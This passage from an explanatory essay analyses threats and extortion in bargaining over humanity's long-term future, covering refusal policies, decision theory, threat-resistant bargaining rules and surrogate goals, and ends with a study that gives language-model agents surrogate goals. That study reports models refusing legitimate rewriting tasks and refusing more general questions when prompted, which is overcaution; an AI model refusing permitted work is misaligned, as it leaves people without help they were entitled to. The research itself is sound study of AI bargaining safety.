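These shares are generous because they assume that all other resources serve the view used to judge the outcome, and in a compromise future many won't. In the numerical example, Group A spent 5 of the world's 100 units at a harm ratio of 12, so the formula would give 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Group B actually ended up at −10 units, or −0.10 on the same scale, because only its own 50 units did any good by its values. For a group that holds a share s of all resources and gets nothing out of the rest, the score is s − w × e and the break-even share is s / w, which was about 4.2 per cent for B. A group that held 1 per cent of the world's resources would reach zero once threats against it used another 1 per cent, even if bads weighed no more than goods.

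### Why bads might weigh more than goods

Some people hold on principle that suffering counts for more than happiness, a view often called negative-leaning. If someone would accept an hour of the worst pain only in return for more than a hundred hours of the greatest joy, their w is above 100.

Other people put a limit on how good a future can be, but none on how bad. *No Easy Eutopia* points out that a view without an upper limit can prefer a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of a wonderful society confined to our solar system, a preference many people find fanatical. A lower limit is harder to defend, because however bad a future is, making it twice as large seems to make it about twice as bad. On a view with an upper limit and no lower one, w grows with the size of the civilisation, since additional goods add less and less while additional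 bads count in full.

The remaining reason is empirical rather than ethical. If harms take fewer resources to produce than equal goods, w is high even for someone who gives equal weight to equal amounts of good and bad. Even if harms don't take fewer resources, threats would tend to push w up. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the very best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all others, and that most groups will miss them. The worst experiences likewise seem far worse than most bad ones. A threatener has a strong incentive to look for whatever its target hates most, so it may come much closer to the worst use of its resources than well-meaning groups come to the best use of theirs.

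This also weakens a common reason for optimism. MacAskill has argued that the worst possible futures are much less likely than the best ones, because people often pursue good things for their own sake but hardly ever pursue bad things for their own sake. That's plausible for a world without threats, but a threatener like Alice can have a motive to bring about bad things even if she doesn't value them for their own sake.

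### Limits on value, and two ways of adding up

The formula subtracts bads from goods, which suits views that value resources linearly. Putting an upper limit on value often makes less difference than one might expect. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, then humanity can change only a small fraction of the total, and value is nearly linear over such a small range. The limit matters only if it applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to get close to it.

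For views of that sort, a great deal depends on when the limit is applied. A joint view subtracts all the bads from all the goods and then limits the result. A separate view limits the goods, and may separately limit the bads, before combining the two.

Take a future with 10 units of goods and 1 unit of bads, and another with 5 units of goods and no bads. Suppose that x units of goods are worth x / (1 + x), which approaches 1 as x grows, and that x units of bads are worth −x / (1 + x). Both kinds of view score the second future at 5/6, or about 0.83. A joint view subtracts the bads from the goods first, so it scores the first future at 9/10. A separate view scores it at 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, roughly half the second future's score. The unit of bads lowers the first future's score by less than 0.01 on the joint view but by 0.5 on the separate view, where doubling the goods from 5 to 10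 adds only about 0.08.

Now suppose one unit is a star system, so that a utopia around a single star is already halfway to the limit. If civilisation fills every star it can reach but gives one star system's worth of resources to bads, then on a separate view the goods are worth just under 1 and the bads −0.5. The total is just under 0.5, so the future is no longer mostly great. *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so executed threats that took 1 per cent of resources would use the equivalent of 200 million galaxies. The goods and bads would then both be very close to their limits, and the total would be about zero. If bads had no limit, the total would be enormously negative.

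On a joint view with equal weights, the same threats make little difference, because goods worth 98 per cent of the reachable universe are left over. With w at 100, though, a small change in the share of resources that threats take can move the future from nearly the best to nearly the worst that a joint view allows. If threats take 0.98 per cent, the surplus of goods is worth about 200 million galaxies, which puts the future practically at the upper limit. If they take 1 per cent, there is a similar surplus of bads, and the future is close to the lower limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill count this sensitivity against joint views. On such a view, a million galaxies of goods and a million galaxies of equally weighty bads cancel out, but adding one utopian star system makes the whole future mostly great.

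Forethought's essay on compromise goes through the main combinations, assuming that executed threats take a small but meaningful share of resources.

| Moral view | Is a mostly great future likely? |
|---|---|
| Upper limit, joint, bads don't weigh heavily | Yes |
| Upper limit, joint, bads weigh heavily | No, because the bads eat into the goods |
| Upper limit, separate, lower limit at least as large | No, and the total is zero at best |
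| Upper limit, separate, lower limit far larger or absent | No, and the total is probably negative |
| No upper limit, bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other groups' projects also serve this view |
| No upper limit, bads weigh heavily | No, because the bads eat into the goods |

The second row needs qualifying because, on a joint view, the share of resources does little damage until it is close to the break-even point. In the fifth row, the main obstacle is the difficulty of trade between linear views, rather than threats, because each view needs almost all the resources.

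Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if threats could be ruled out, only the linear views would miss a mostly great future. Views with a low upper limit would do well, because a small part of the universe is enough to satisfy them, and other groups could give up that much with little loss. So the views that would gain most reliably from compromise include those on which executed threats most easily spoil the future.

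Bringing more groups into the bargain doesn't clearly help these views either. The usual argument for including more groups is that at least one will then produce what a given view values. In the comments on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Moorhouse wrote that reasonable views with diminishing returns to goods will be more sensitive to bads. He added that if there are particular ways of producing a lot of disvalue, the expected amount of it could grow with the number of actors, much as the goods do.

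### Where the argument can be resisted

A classical utilitarian can accept this arithmetic without being very worried. If goods and bads have equal weight, and harm is no easier to produce than good, threats would have to consume a quarter of all resources to keep an otherwise perfect future from being mostly great. The views that are so sensitive to small amounts of bads also have problems. Those that add up goods and bads separately need to specify the unit they apply to. If someone's good year includes a bad hour, the verdict depends on whether the view adds up hours, lives or whole societies, and no choice looks obviously right.

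Moorhouse and MacAskill still find it more natural to add up goods and bads separately, and they reject lower limits on both separate and joint views. Close to a lower limit, it could be right on a separate view to add any amount of misery to gain a few goods. On a joint view, it could be right to toss a coin between vastly more misery and just enough goods to cancel the existing misery. They conclude that, among views with an upper limit, separate views with no meaningful lower limit are perhaps the least implausible. Executed threats also do the most damage on those views.

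The share e could also be tiny. The 1 per cent in the footnote is only an illustration, and capable groups have good reason to avoid carrying out threats because both sides lose when that happens. Threats that succeed use up no resources, though the target still loses what it concedes. For each moral view, e should include only what that view counts as bad. A utilitarian, for example, may not mind if someone spoils a landscape to punish environmentalists. But almost every view counts suffering as bad, so carrying out a threat to cause suffering would make the future worse on many views at once, even if the threat was aimed at one group.

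If the worst feasible future is w times as bad as the best is good, a small share is reassuring only when w is moderate. The break-even formula also applies to probabilities, so a 1 / (1 + w) chance of the worst future cancels the remaining chance of the best. *No Easy Eutopia* illustrates this kind of asymmetry with a view that scores the worst future at −10,000. On that view, w is 10,000, so a 1 in 10,001 chance of the worst future would reduce the expected value to zero even if the best future were otherwise certain.

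Moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, would give only limited protection against threats. A reader of *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the compromise essay, asked whether blackmail would still be bad in expectation if realism is true. More intelligent agents might then become better at judging how confident to be in their moral views. But groups that agree about morality can still want different things, so they could still threaten each other. Alice, for example, could know that mistreating animals is terrible and not care. The compromise essay itself argues that people who learned the moral truth might not be moved by it.

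The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a future is only "worse than nothing" according to a particular moral view, and most people are unsure which view is right, so they need a way to combine several. *No Easy Eutopia* considers someone with equal confidence in three views, all of which score extinction at 0 and the best future at 1. Two of them score the worst future at −1 and the third scores it at −10,000. A simple average of these scores for the worst future is about −3,334, so the third view determines the answer to nearly every question about threats.

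That result comes from assuming that all three views have equally much at stake between extinction and the best future, which one need not assume. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, which offers a 90 per cent chance of a utopia in our solar system and no chance of a dystopia, with an ambitious one, which offers a 70 per cent chance of the best future and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. With the simple average, the ambitious option is far worse than extinction. If one instead matches the views in pairs, at the points where they seem to agree, it is far more attractive than the cautious option. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no firm conclusion about which method is right, but they say people should try hard to prevent executed threats, even at considerable sacrifice, because most of the views they considered are sensitive to them.

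### MacAskill's estimate and the futures it sets aside

In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given that humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. According to Forethought's essay, the arguments about convergence and trade later raised his estimate closer to 10 per cent, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent.

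In his summary, he writes that the prospect of compromise is enough to keep the figure comfortably above 1 per cent, "at least when putting s-risks to the side (a big caveat!)". S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and executed threats are one possible cause of such suffering. In the next sentence he guesses 5 to 10 per cent, but he doesn't say whether that figure also excludes s-risks.

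A future that starts at 10 per cent of its potential value has much less to lose than a perfect one. If executed threats take a share e of resources, the rest achieve a fraction g of what they could, and bads weigh w times as much as goods, the value of the future is g(1 − e) − w × e. This falls to zero when e reaches g / (g + w). With equal weights and g at 10 per cent, executed threats would cancel everything if they took about 9 per cent of resources, compared with 50 per cent if g were 100 per cent. With g at 5 per cent, a little under 5 per cent would be enough. If bads weighed 100 times as much as goods, the break-even share for these two values of g would be between 0.05 and 0.1 per cent. So someone who accepts MacAskill's estimate for a future without threats should be more worried about threats than the footnote's figures imply.

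Critics have complained that the series these essays belong to ignores negative futures. One critic pointed to a model in *No Easy Eutopia* that treats the value of the future as a product of many factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each between 0 and 1. Such a product can never be negative, so the model can't represent futures worse than an empty one, including those that executed threats could produce. The critic considered this a major mistake because, if negative futures are a real possibility, some ways of increasing humanity's power could do harm.

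Replying to a similar complaint, Moorhouse agreed that the series doesn't discuss negative futures. He said that he and MacAskill wanted a more focused argument about how to make good futures better, and that the omission didn't reflect a belief that negative futures are very unlikely or not worth attention. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) describes the project the same way. This reasonably explains why the essays say so little about negative futures, and *Convergence and Compromise* does warn that threats could make a compromise future worse than extinction. But the reply doesn't help anyone who wants to use the 5 to 10 per cent as an all-things-considered estimate of how good the future will be.

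The omission can even reverse a practical conclusion. In *Supplement*, MacAskill (2026) multiplies the chance of surviving this century by the expected value of the future given survival. He assumes that this expected value is positive and notes that it should include s-risks. He then asks what someone should think if they learn that their own efforts averted a catastrophe. In his example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a future worth 19 per cent of the best and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a future worth 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. The average value is 10 per cent. But learning that a catastrophe needed averting raises the probability of a badly run world from 50 to 95 per cent, which lowers the expected value of the saved future to 1.9 per cent.

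Suppose that in the badly run world, executed threats also use 3 per cent of resources, with goods and bads weighing equally. Its future is then worth about −2 per cent. The average over both worlds is still positive, at 8.5 per cent, but the expected value of the future that was saved is now about −1 per cent. MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that worlds with a high risk of catastrophe may also have more threats, and that on some moral views averting the catastrophe would then be bad, even for someone who expects the future as a whole to be better than extinction.

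## Refusing to concede, and when refusal works

If targets never conceded, a threatener who knew this would have no reason to threaten them. Suppose A can reliably predict how B will respond. If B always concedes, A will threaten it and take 27.5 of its 50 units. If B never concedes, A would end up with 45 units by making a binding threat and 50 by making none. A therefore makes no threat, and B keeps all 50 of its units.

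B can also have a policy of refusing extortion and still trade. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to extortion encourages others to try it, while making an ordinary bargain gives nobody a reason to harm you. The essay suggests this may be why many people feel strongly that you shouldn't give in.

The policy works only if B really would refuse a threat that had already arrived, and at that point refusing looks like a mistake.

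### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Suppose A has bound itself and B finds out. B can concede and score 22.5, or refuse and score −10. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects given the agent's current situation. B can't undo A's commitment, so the theory recommends conceding. But A could predict this, which is why it made the threat.

Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned what situation it was in. Before hearing from A, B would have expected 50 from a policy of refusing and 22.5 from a policy of conceding, so B refuses even after A makes a threat.

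Logical decision theory, a related family of views, supports the same policy with an argument about prediction. If A predicts B by working through B's way of deciding, then A's prediction and B's choice come from the same calculation. B should therefore choose as if it were determining both. If B would refuse, an accurate A would have predicted this and not made the threat.

This is the target's side of the dispute about whether it can be rational to carry out a failed threat. In both cases, one camp judges an act by the policy it belongs to and the other judges it on its own merits. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests reconciling the two camps by treating functional decision theory, one of the logical theories, as a theory of commitment instead of a rival to causal decision theory. Its example is a near-perfect predictor who demands $100 to keep an embarrassing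 secret.

DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), likewise argues that followers of causal decision theory can commit in advance to any policy that would benefit them. The two approaches still differ when B has made no commitment that others could see, but DiGiovanni sees no reason to think agents who act as if they had committed will do better in such cases. So for B, the choice of theory may matter less than whether A could learn B's policy before binding itself.

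B also has to apply the policy to the right cases. A bank repossesses the houses of people who stop paying their mortgages because it wants its money back. It would do so even if it expected no borrower to give in, so refusing to pay wouldn't deter it. Similarly, a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder, since boulders roll onto roads whether or not drivers swerve. Threateners therefore have a reason to make their threats look like obstacles that would be there anyway. A company might, for instance, have complaints handled by staff who have no authority to offer a refund. B should treat an obstacle as a threat if somebody put it there because they expected B to give in.

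### The price of refusing

If the threatener is already bound to carry out its threat, refusing leaves B 32.5 units worse off than conceding. Whether a policy of refusing is worthwhile depends on how many threats it prevents.

If the demand is 27.5 units, refusing is better on average only if it prevents more than about 54 per cent of the threats B would face if it conceded. If the demand is only 20 units, refusing has to prevent two thirds of them. These are the same odds as when B binds itself blindly in a commitment race.

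A policy that passes this test may still be bad for others, because it can increase the amount of harm that threateners carry out. Suppose B would face one threat if it always conceded, and that refusing prevents the threat 80 per cent of the time. Refusing then gives B an average of 38, well above 22.5. But A does the harm one time in five, and it would never do so if B always conceded. A third group that hates the same harm, and doesn't care whether A or B holds the resources, would prefer B to concede, unless B's concessions encouraged threats against others.

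### Conceding some of the time

B can deter A without always refusing, as long as it concedes rarely enough that A would do better by leaving it alone. Demanding 27.5 units stops being worthwhile for A once A expects B to refuse more than about 85 per cent of the time, so B can concede at random, slightly less than 15 per cent of the time. A threatener who understands this has no reason to threaten B, and if one does so anyway, B still has some chance of avoiding the harm because it sometimes concedes.

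The safe probability is higher for smaller demands. B has to stay just below the figures in the middle column.

| A demands | B can concede up to | B's average score if A is bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 50% | 17.5 |
| 10 units | 33% | 6.7 |
| 20 units | 20% | −2 |
| 27.5 units | 15% | −5 |
| 50 units | 9% | −9.1 |

With a demand of 27.5, B averages −5 against a bound threatener, compared with −10 if it always refuses. This is better, but still worse than nothing by B's values.

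The idea came from a more forgiving rule for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI, proposed that a player who considers an even split fair should sometimes accept less. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, she should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that he expects slightly less than the $5 he would have got from an even split. She would accept even a $1 offer more than half the time. The rule isn't meant to punish the proposer, who may have made an honest mistake about what is fair.

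The two rules are special cases of one formula. Let F be what the other side gets from a fair outcome, D what it gets if its demand succeeds, and E what it gets if the demand fails. The probability of conceding has to be below

(F − E) / (D − E)

In the ultimatum game this is (5 − 0) / (6 − 0), or 83 per cent. In the threat it is (50 − 45) / (77.5 − 45), or 15 per cent. The proposer loses its entire fair share of $5 if the other player rejects, while A loses only a tenth of its 50 units by executing the threat, so B has to refuse much more often to deter A.

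The rule looks best in the game of chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. Suppose a crash gives each −100, and if only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each an average of 2. If one driver commits himself to going straight, the other can swerve up to 102 / 105, or 97 per cent, of the time without making the commitment worthwhile, so he has to refuse only about 3 per cent of the time. Random concession helps least against threats with a high harm ratio, which do the most harm for each unit the threatener loses, because the threatener risks so little. If A asks for the concession in Nash's model, the highest safe probability of conceding is 2 / (k + 1), where k is the harm ratio. That is a half at a ratio of 3 and only 2 per cent at a ratio of 100.

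B also has to know what A stands to lose. If B conceded 15 per cent of the time and carrying out the threat would really use up only 2 units, A would gain about 2.4 units on average by making the threat. A therefore has a reason to exaggerate its losses. If B knows nothing about those losses, it has to refuse every time.

### A bargaining rule that ignores threats

B could also try to agree with A on a way of bargaining that gives threats no weight. Under Nash's formula, A gains from the harm it can do, because it gets half the total plus half the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. The ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", keeps this structure but replaces the disagreement payoffs with values that threats don't improve.

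It asks how much each side could get by moving first against an opponent who then simply does what is best for itself. The first mover chooses an action, and pays the other just enough to join in whatever makes the total as large as possible from there. The rule then averages over who moves first. Take the example again, and suppose A moves first:

- If A leaves B alone, the total is 100 and B could get 50 without A's payment, so A can extract 50.
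- If A does the harm, the total is 35 and B could get −10 without A's payment, so A can extract 35 − (−10) = 45.

The harm to B lowers the total and B's fallback by the same 60 units, so it cancels out. All that remains is the 5 units that A spent. A therefore does best by leaving B alone and extracting 50. If B moves first, A can secure 50 for itself, so B can also extract 50. The ROSE value then gives A

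½ × 100 + ½ × (50 − 50) = 50

compared with 77.5 under Nash's formula. Raising the harm to 600 would change nothing.

In a simple case, where one side chooses an action and the other can only pay, a proof shows that this is the only rule that meets five reasonable conditions. The rule must waste nothing, give each side at least what it could secure alone, ignore duplicate options, never penalise the side that acts for having more options, and give no weight to a power to destroy the other's payoff. When both sides can act, it is less settled whether the ROSE value is the uniquely right rule.

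The rule protects B only if A gains nothing from the harm itself. If A would gain 5 units by doing it, the ROSE value gives A 55, so B gives up 5 units to prevent it. That seems fair for someone like Rebecca, the gun rights donor, who had her own reasons to act. But A could change its preferences until it valued the outcome in which it does the harm at 70. If the rule treats those preferences like any others, it gives A 70 and B 30, exactly as if A's original demand for 20 units had succeeded. A rule that resists threats would therefore also have to take into account how the parties acquired their preferences.

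The rule also gives A no reason to adopt it. A does better under Nash's formula, and better still if it can bind itself to a large demand. DiGiovanni is therefore less interested in finding more rules that treat both sides alike than in the incentives to reject all such rules.

### Who is watching

A threatener who knows that B will refuse may still threaten B to intimidate others. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong imagines an extortionist with twenty targets. If one resists, the extortionist can punish it to deter the other nineteen from resisting. He may even want one to resist, because full payment from nineteen could be worth more than grudging, partial payment from twenty.

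In the example, if A plans to demand 27.5 units from each of nineteen other groups, it could gain 522.5 units in total. Carrying out its threat against B uses only 5 units, so it is worthwhile if it makes each of the others 1 percentage point more likely to concede. B's reputation for refusing then doesn't protect it, and may even make B a convenient group to punish as an example. But if all twenty groups were known to refuse, carrying out the threat wouldn't win A any concessions, so B's safety depends partly on whether the other targets would refuse too.

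Armstrong contrasts extortion with brinkmanship, which is threatening to wreck a mutually beneficial deal unless one gets better terms. Someone who wrecks a deal also gains a reputation, but that reputation drives away future partners, who can deal with somebody else. Refusing an unfair deal is therefore much easier than refusing extortion. The distinction breaks down if the other side has no one else to deal with. When a reader raised the case of a dominant retailer that squeezes its suppliers, Armstrong classed it as extortion, because a small supplier with only one possible buyer has to sell to it or go out of business.

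How well refusal works then depends on the number of parties on each side:

| | One possible target | Many possible targets |
|---|---|---|
| One possible threatener | No audience, so the outcome depends on the two parties | Extortion is hard to resist |
| Many possible threateners | The target has a strong reason to refuse all of them | Several stable patterns are possible |

Armstrong's example of a lone target is a government facing many terrorist groups. Paying one would encourage the rest, while a group that carries out its threat has no other government to impress. The example fits the theory but matches kidnapping records less well, since kidnappers can usually choose among the citizens of several countries. His example of two parties without an audience is the Cold War, where he thinks extortion and brinkmanship were nearly the same because the superpowers had no clear default to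 return to.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* expresses less confidence that carrying out threats earns a useful reputation. It notes that members of the mafia may gain respect this way, but suggests that in most settings doing so would probably harm the threatener's reputation. Even if a single settlement decided the whole future, leaving no later targets to impress, A might want to influence the other parties to it.

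### Threateners who take no notice

The case for refusal assumes that A will look at B's policy and respond to it. DiGiovanni asks why A should. B has made its own policy independent of A's so that A can't exploit it, and A can do the same. If A expects many targets to concede to an irrevocable threat, it may commit to one without checking whether B would concede.

Defenders of refusal reply that committing first shouldn't give A an advantage. B can ignore who committed first, and refuse an old threat as firmly as a new one. If A expects this, it gains nothing from committing early. This argument holds for a threatener that considers how B will respond, but the danger comes from one that chose not to consider it before committing.

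Such a threatener isn't necessarily foolish, because A loses only 5 units if it wrongly expects B to concede, while B loses 32.5 if it wrongly expects A to respond to B's policy. DiGiovanni illustrates the problem with chicken, in which both drivers risk the same crash, but in this example A has less to lose than B.

There are also reasons to expect fewer such threats. Targets could cooperate with each other in refusing, and a threatener who expects to meet many stubborn targets has reason to hesitate before binding itself. DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, since a wider range of agents will accept fair ones, and he thinks very capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. But he thinks people are too confident when they claim that a policy of refusal is enough to solve the problem.

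Some of that confidence rests on the hope that all sufficiently capable agents will come to reason alike, so each can count on the others to make fair demands. DiGiovanni gives several reasons for doubt. AI systems may have to bargain over large stakes before they are very good at it. Two agents who accept the same decision theory may still describe the situation differently or notice different evidence. And the best way to bargain depends on the opponent, so agents who have dealt with different opponents may learn different lessons.

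### Disagreement about what is fair

B's policy also requires it to decide which demands are threats. Suppose A sincerely believes that an old agreement entitles it to 60 of the 100 units, and says it will do the harm unless B hands over the missing 10. B thinks each side should keep 50. To avoid rewarding what it sees as extortion, B can concede at most a third of the time. If A is bound to follow through, it does the harm in two cases out of three, and B averages 6.7 when it could have had 40 by conceding. This happens even though neither side thinks it is extorting the other.

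In the ultimatum game, a disagreement of the same size, where one player thinks 60–40 is fair and the other thinks 50–50 is, causes only about one deal in six to fail. Random concession therefore works well for honest disagreements about how to share a gain, but badly for the same disagreements once one side backs its claim with a threat of serious harm.

People who deal with each other repeatedly might come to share an idea of fairness. But if B moves its idea of fairness toward A's every time a dispute ends badly, A can again exploit B by being stubborn.

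DiGiovanni discusses another of Yudkowsky's proposals, which lets the parties disagree about fairness without fighting. Each side first offers the deal it considers fair. If the other side refuses, it offers deals that get worse for both, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other in place of 100 each, then 96 and 98. When both sides do this, their offers should eventually meet. The final deal wastes some value but is better than a fight, and neither side gains by starting with a more self-serving idea of fairness.

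A determined bargainer may still refuse to take part. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI called Clippy is confident that its opponent, Friendly, will back down. Clippy stays out of the procedure because it worries that if it joins, Friendly will no longer fear a damaging fight and so will ask for more. Friendly could promise not to ask for more, but to check that promise, Clippy would need to know what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out, which is hard to verify.

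### Policies built on guesses

An updateless agent chooses its policy using its prior, the beliefs it held before it learned about its situation. Suppose B is sure to face a threat if its policy is to concede, and that under its prior, 30 per cent of threateners would threaten it even if it always refused. It then expects 50 − 0.3 × 60 = 32 from refusing, which is better than the 22.5 it expects from conceding. If the figure is 60 per cent, it expects only 14 from refusing and should concede. Updateless decision theory doesn't specify which prior B should have. A fully updateless B would also keep to the policy that was best under its prior, even if everything it later learned about threateners favoured the other policy.

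The threatener may also be updateless. DiGiovanni points out that if two updateless agents both ignore what they learn about the other's demand when setting their own, they are back in a game of chicken in which both choose at once. If A's prior is that a fifth of targets will concede, A should bind itself. If B's prior is that a third of threateners will ignore its policy, B should refuse. Both beliefs are reasonable and neither agent has reasoned incorrectly, but A ends up with 45 and B with −10.

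Learning more before settling on a policy can expose B to exploitation because, as in a commitment race, A can try to use whatever B is willing to learn from. If B ignores evidence about threateners, it is harder to exploit, but its policy is based on what it believed when it knew least. B could try to put off learning what possible threateners might do until it has worked out how it wants to bargain, and learn about everything else in the meantime. The two may be hard to separate, since much of what B learns about the world will also be evidence about the groups that live there.

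*Open-minded updatelessness* addresses the narrower problem of how an updateless agent should respond when it becomes aware of possibilities it had never considered. According to DiGiovanni, an open-minded agent could avoid commitments that were bad only because it had overlooked something, such as a fairer way to divide the resources. It could still clash with an agent that had thought of everything and expected it to give way.

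*Open-minded updatelessness* also warns that agents known to be updateless have an advantage in commitment races. Early AI systems may therefore be under pressure to become updateless quickly, and may adopt a version that handles new possibilities badly. To gain the advantage, an agent has to convince others that it is updateless. DiGiovanni thinks this could be difficult, because using what one has learned works well in the vast majority of decisions, so others may expect an agent to do so when threatened.

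## Redirecting threats so that carrying them out does little harm

A target that refuses on principle to give in may face fewer threats, but it still suffers the full harm whenever somebody carries one out. It could instead try to change what others threaten to do.

Suppose B has an agent negotiate for it, such as an AI system or a human successor. The agent shares B's values, but it also counts it as a loss of 60 if A burns 5 units of its own resources because the agent refused a demand. That is as large as the loss from the harm B really fears. A can then threaten to burn 5 units instead of threatening that harm. A risks the same 5 units as before and is just as likely to get what it wants. But if the agent refuses and A carries out the threat, B loses nothing by its own values, because B doesn't care what A burns.

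| What happens | A's score | B's score, ordinary threat | B's score, redirected threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's agent concedes 20 units | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| B's agent refuses, A executes the threat | 45 | −10 | 50 |

If the agent refuses one demand in five, B averages 34 with redirected threats and 22 with ordinary ones, while A averages 65 either way. B gains more from redirection when refusals are more common. In the earlier example of 100 pairs of groups, each target lost 53.5 units on average. If the threateners had burned their 5 units instead of doing the harm, the average loss would have been 5.5.

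The agent's extra aim is called a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did there in 2016. Baumann named it a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In his example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive. To protect herself from death threats, she comes to care intensely that nobody makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Alice may still pay him, so the surrogate goal protects her life but not her money.

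### What a surrogate goal needs

A has to believe that the agent really has the surrogate goal. If A thinks the agent is pretending, A will threaten the real harm instead. B is then no worse off than without the surrogate goal, because the agent still cares about the real harm as well. But once the agent has the new goal, it would rather keep it secret, since anyone who knows about the goal can use it to make threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it.

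People usually judge what others value by what they do. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that this creates a dilemma. An agent can make its goal believable by spending a lot on stopping people from burning resources, but this wastes B's resources. If it ignores burning instead, it wastes nothing but gives A little reason to believe it has the goal. Letting A inspect the agent's goals directly would avoid the dilemma. The goal could also be dormant, so the agent minds burning only when somebody does it to carry out a threat. The agent then has to tell threats from ordinary trade, which is difficult when the parties disagree about the default.

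Burning must also be no more expensive for A than doing the harm. If A has to burn 6 units to match a harm that takes 5, it will threaten the harm. If it has to burn only 3, it will prefer to threaten burning, but B's bargaining position gets worse. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this with Nash's bargaining solution. Let T be the target's loss if the threatener carries out the threat, C the threatener's own loss, and α the threat's credibility, between 0 and 1. The concession is then

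α(T − C) / 2

With T = 60, C = 5 and α = 1, B concedes 27.5 units, as before. Reducing A's loss from the surrogate threat to C = 3 raises B's concession by 1 unit, to 28.5.

B may have to accept this because A knows more than B about how many units the harm would take. If B thinks it might take as few as 3, B has to set the surrogate just below 3 to be sure that A will prefer it. If B knew the exact number, it could set the surrogate just below that instead.

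The agent must also concede to the surrogate threat as readily as it would to an equally credible threat of the real harm. If it refuses more often because burning is harmless, A will go back to threatening the real harm, but if it concedes more often, A will extract more from B. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this condition concession equivalence, and notes that an agent can meet it without broadly changing its preferences, since only its response to the surrogate threat has to change.

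There are further complications in Baumann's original proposal:

- A might threaten to do both things at once. It has less reason to if the agent's surrogate goal has no upper limit, for instance if the agent counts every burned unit as a loss of 12. A can then raise the stakes by burning more.
- Another group may hate the same harm as B. A can threaten both groups with the same 5 units if it threatens the real harm. If the groups have different surrogate goals, it would have to burn 5 units for each, so it may prefer the real harm.
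- An agent that really minds burning has a reason to adopt yet another surrogate goal to protect the first one, or to get rid of the first one. Yudkowsky, who had a similar idea independently, thought this defeated it. Baumann replies that the agent could commit itself to keeping its new values, and that an updateless agent could follow the same policy without changing its values at all.

A surrogate goal also can't deflect an action the other side wants to take for its own sake. Rebecca wants her $1,000 to go to the gun rights charity, so she has no reason to burn it instead. The same is true if A has already changed its preferences so that it wants to do the harm after a refusal. B's agent would have to be in place before A makes that change, or A would have to change its preferences again.

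### A test with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing a threatener from burning its own money. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the same to carry out. In one, a restaurant owner has refused to pay a fraudulent company for a listing in its directory. The company's ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and its surrogate threat is to burn the money it would have spent spreading them.

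The model had to give in or refuse. The researchers took 20 answers per scenario to estimate how likely it was to give in. They wanted the modified model to respond to the surrogate threat as the unmodified model had responded to the ordinary one, and they tried four methods:

- **Prompting:** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** They trained the model further on example answers, so that it would give in to surrogate threats as often as it had given in to ordinary ones.
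- **Three steps:** They asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, they asked the model in a separate conversation to rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and in another to respond to the rewritten version.
- **Three steps with trained rewriting:** They followed the same steps, but first fine-tuned a model to rewrite surrogate threats as ordinary ones.

The last conversation of the three-step method doesn't need to mention surrogate goals, so the model can't refuse on the grounds that burned money does no real harm.

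Fine-tuning gave the closest match between the two kinds of threat, and the three-step method came a close second. Prompting did much worse, and the three-step method beat it even without the trained rewriting. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged. But the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which often refused to rewrite threats, so its three-step test covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

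To look for side effects, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the model's probability of stepping in by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. Prompting changed it by a little over 5 points if the model could reason before answering, and by more than 10 if it couldn't. Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some tests of general ability, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4 did as well as before. The three-step method had little or no effect on these tests, so the researchers preferred it overall.

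These results depend on a baseline that the researchers partly shaped. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the match trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. The researchers wrote longer instructions to correct both problems. The experiment also had no threatener, so it doesn't show whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it.

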